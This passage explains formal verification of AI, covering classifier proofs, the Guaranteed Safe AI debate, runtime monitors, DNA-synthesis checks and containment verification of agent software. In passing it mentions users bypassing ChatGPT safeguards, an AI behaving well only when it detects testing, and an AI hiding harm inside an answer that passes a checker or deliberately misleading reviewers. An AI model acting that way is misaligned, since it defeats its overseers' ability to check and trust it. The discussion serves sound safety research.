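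A proof about a faulty box correctly shows that the classifier gives every point in it the same class, even though that class is wrong for at least one of the sentences in the box. This does little harm with robot questions, since the chatbot merely mentions that it is a machine when nobody asked. But if the boxes were meant to contain only safe requests, the classifier would provably accept a dangerous request that fell inside one.

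The variants that define a box can also be wrong. Two people each judged 50 of Vicuna's rephrasings from the robot dataset. One decided that 20% no longer belonged to the original class and the other decided that 24% didn't, though they often disagreed about individual sentences. When Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna to rephrase the medical query "Hair loss!", one of its suggestions was "Baldness is upon thee!" A verifier can't detect a badly chosen variant, because it receives only the box.

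### From a network to a whole program

What people usually want is a property of a program that contains a network. Cordeiro and colleagues divide the proof of such a property into three lemmas. Here f is the trained network, and its *conversions* are the steps that turn real-world quantities into the network's inputs and its outputs back into real-world quantities:

- **Network lemma:** f has the network property.
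- **Conversion lemma:** for every network g, if g has the network property, then g together with its conversions has the solution property.
- **Program lemma:** for every component h, if h has the solution property, then the program that uses h has the program property.

The car in a crosswind, from the section on writing expectations, fits this scheme. The network property limits the steering output in terms of the rescaled sensor readings, and a solver can prove it. The solution property is the same limit with the rescaling undone, so that the readings are in metres. The program property is that the car stays on the road. Proving the program lemma requires assumptions about how the car moves, how quickly the wind changes and how far off the sensor can be.

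Only the network lemma depends on the trained weights. If the developers retrain the network, they have to run the solver again, but the other two lemmas still hold because they cover every possible network.

Conversions can unintentionally widen a property. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input coded as 0 or 1. Treating the two values as separate cases slows the solver down, so people usually let the input be any number from 0 to 1. A proof then covers more inputs than it needs to, which is harmless, but a counterexample at 0.97 relies on an input that can't occur.

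The conversion lemma can't be stated in full for the sentence classifiers. It would have to establish that every question about being a robot has a vector in one of the proved boxes, but "every question about being a robot" has no mathematical definition. The pedestrian detector has the same problem.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that anyone can write a formal specification for a car component that tells people from other objects, but think it may be unnecessary. An engineer can specify the whole car instead, for example by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from every object while it is moving. That requirement is easy to write down, but proving it requires a model of the traffic around the car. They acknowledge that it may be impossible even to list the model's variables. A model that allowed for everything that might happen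 would also produce too many false alarms to be useful. They suggest working out which assumptions the proof depends on and having the car check that they hold as it drives.

### Proofs about the world

Supporters of *guaranteed safe AI* want to extend proofs about whole systems to AI that is far more capable. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define the approach by three components:

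- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which defines the effects that are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which provides a checkable guarantee that the AI meets the specification, relative to the world model

The co-authors include Wing, Seshia and Clark Barrett, a co-developer of Reluplex. They use "guarantee" to mean a proof, a limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes reliable with enough computation.

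They mainly argue that tests can't justify enough confidence in a dangerous system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Relying on tests also means assuming that conditions will stay the same, but human drivers, for instance, may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. An AI could also behave well only when it detects that it is being tested. These are good reasons not to treat a passed test as a proof, but they don't show that a proof is possible.

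Dalrymple and colleagues also point to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. Engineers did this by calculating loads and adding safety margins, not by proving that a bridge can't fall, so the comparison supports quantitative models more than formal proof.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the testing tool Hypothesis, responds to such proposals in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. The central objection is that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer to spend that effort analysing specific threats. Another objection is that even a small language model is far too large to verify. This is true of current verifiers, but it doesn't apply to designs in which the AI never acts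 directly and a separate program checks each output against the specification before anything happens. That program doesn't need to analyse the AI's weights.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the position paper's co-authors, agrees that no model matches the world exactly but argues that it doesn't have to. For example, a model can correctly bound a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. Enclosing a ReLU in a triangle uses the same idea.

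Anyone can prove that the triangle contains the ReLU, because the ReLU has a definition. The limit of 50 degrees, however, comes from physics and measurement, so the evidence for it may be very strong but isn't a proof. Raising the limit to 80 degrees would make it safer to rely on, but would also make the verifier reject more harmless actions, which is the difficulty Seshia and colleagues describe.

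The reply's second safeguard is a monitor that compares the world with the model while the system runs, and hands control to a simpler backup if they diverge. The verifier then has less to prove, since it can be enough to show that, for the next couple of steps, the backup could still return the system to safety. This suits a machine that can slow down or stop, but is much less useful if the first sign of trouble is already irreversible, such as the release of a pathogen.

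A clever AI might also hide something harmful inside an answer that passes the check. One proposed defense is to require a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so the AI could only give that answer or decline. Most practical tasks have many acceptable answers, so the fallback is to limit the AI's freedom to choose among them.

The disagreement is sharpest over DNA. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that machines that synthesise DNA should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since nobody knows what much of the genetic material in the human body does. The reply argues that a narrower proof would be enough to show that a virus can't infect people. A program would compare every protein of the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, and approve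 the virus only if no pair could let it into a cell. This test would also block some useful gene therapies.

Even if that check worked, it would prove much less than "safe for humans". A toxin gene, for example, could cause harm without any virus entering a cell. The check would also depend on a complete list of surface proteins and on predictions that never miss a dangerous pair. According to the reply itself, the full scheme is too hard for current technology.

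The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The reply doesn't promise complete safety, and it says natural language is too open-ended for anyone to prove that a chatbot is safe. It recommends the approach for software and for areas that science already describes well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds also supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. They still disagree about how much the approach would reduce the largest risks. The reply argues that secure infrastructure would limit the damage a hostile person or AI could do.

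### When AI systems write the proofs

Verified software used to take so much expert labour that few projects could afford it, but AI is changing this. The reply to critics mentions that success rates on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, rose from 26% to 63% in a year, and AI systems have since far exceeded that. An AI coding agent under human direction built most of the verifier that came second at VNN-COMP 2026.

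Making proofs easier to produce doesn't remove the critics' main objection, which is that the hardest steps are writing the world model and the specification, before any proof begins. A small program can check a proof no matter who or what wrote it, but no program can check in the same way that a world model is true or that a specification expresses what people want. The reply proposes that AI assistants suggest parts of a world model and look for surprising consequences, and that human experts review the result. It advises against automating the work completely, because an AI could make mistakes or deliberately mislead people. Human review therefore still limits how large and detailed a trustworthy world model can be.

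There may be limits that better AI can't remove. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that some obstacles to proving that an AI complies with a policy are fundamental, not just a matter of computing power. Its argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Such general limits don't rule out proofs about particular systems. For example, despite Rice's theorem, engineers have verified programs that they designed with verification in mind.

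*Containment Verification* (2026) takes that route by proving properties of the software through which an AI agent acts, so that they hold whatever the AI's goals are. These properties can be stated only in terms of the actions, arguments and states that the software represents explicitly. "Never delete a file outside this folder" could qualify if the software records each deletion and the file's location, but "never write a misleading email" would first need a definition of "misleading" in those terms. The proof applies to a mathematical description of the software, not to the running Python code, and leaves out timing, hardware and the effects of several processes running at once.

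The paper also reports a specification that passed the verifier and three other automatic checks but left the running system's safety-relevant behaviour unmonitored. To prevent this, the paper suggests confirming, before the final proof, that the situations each safety rule covers can arise. This is the same precaution as using a solver to check whether any input meets the precondition.
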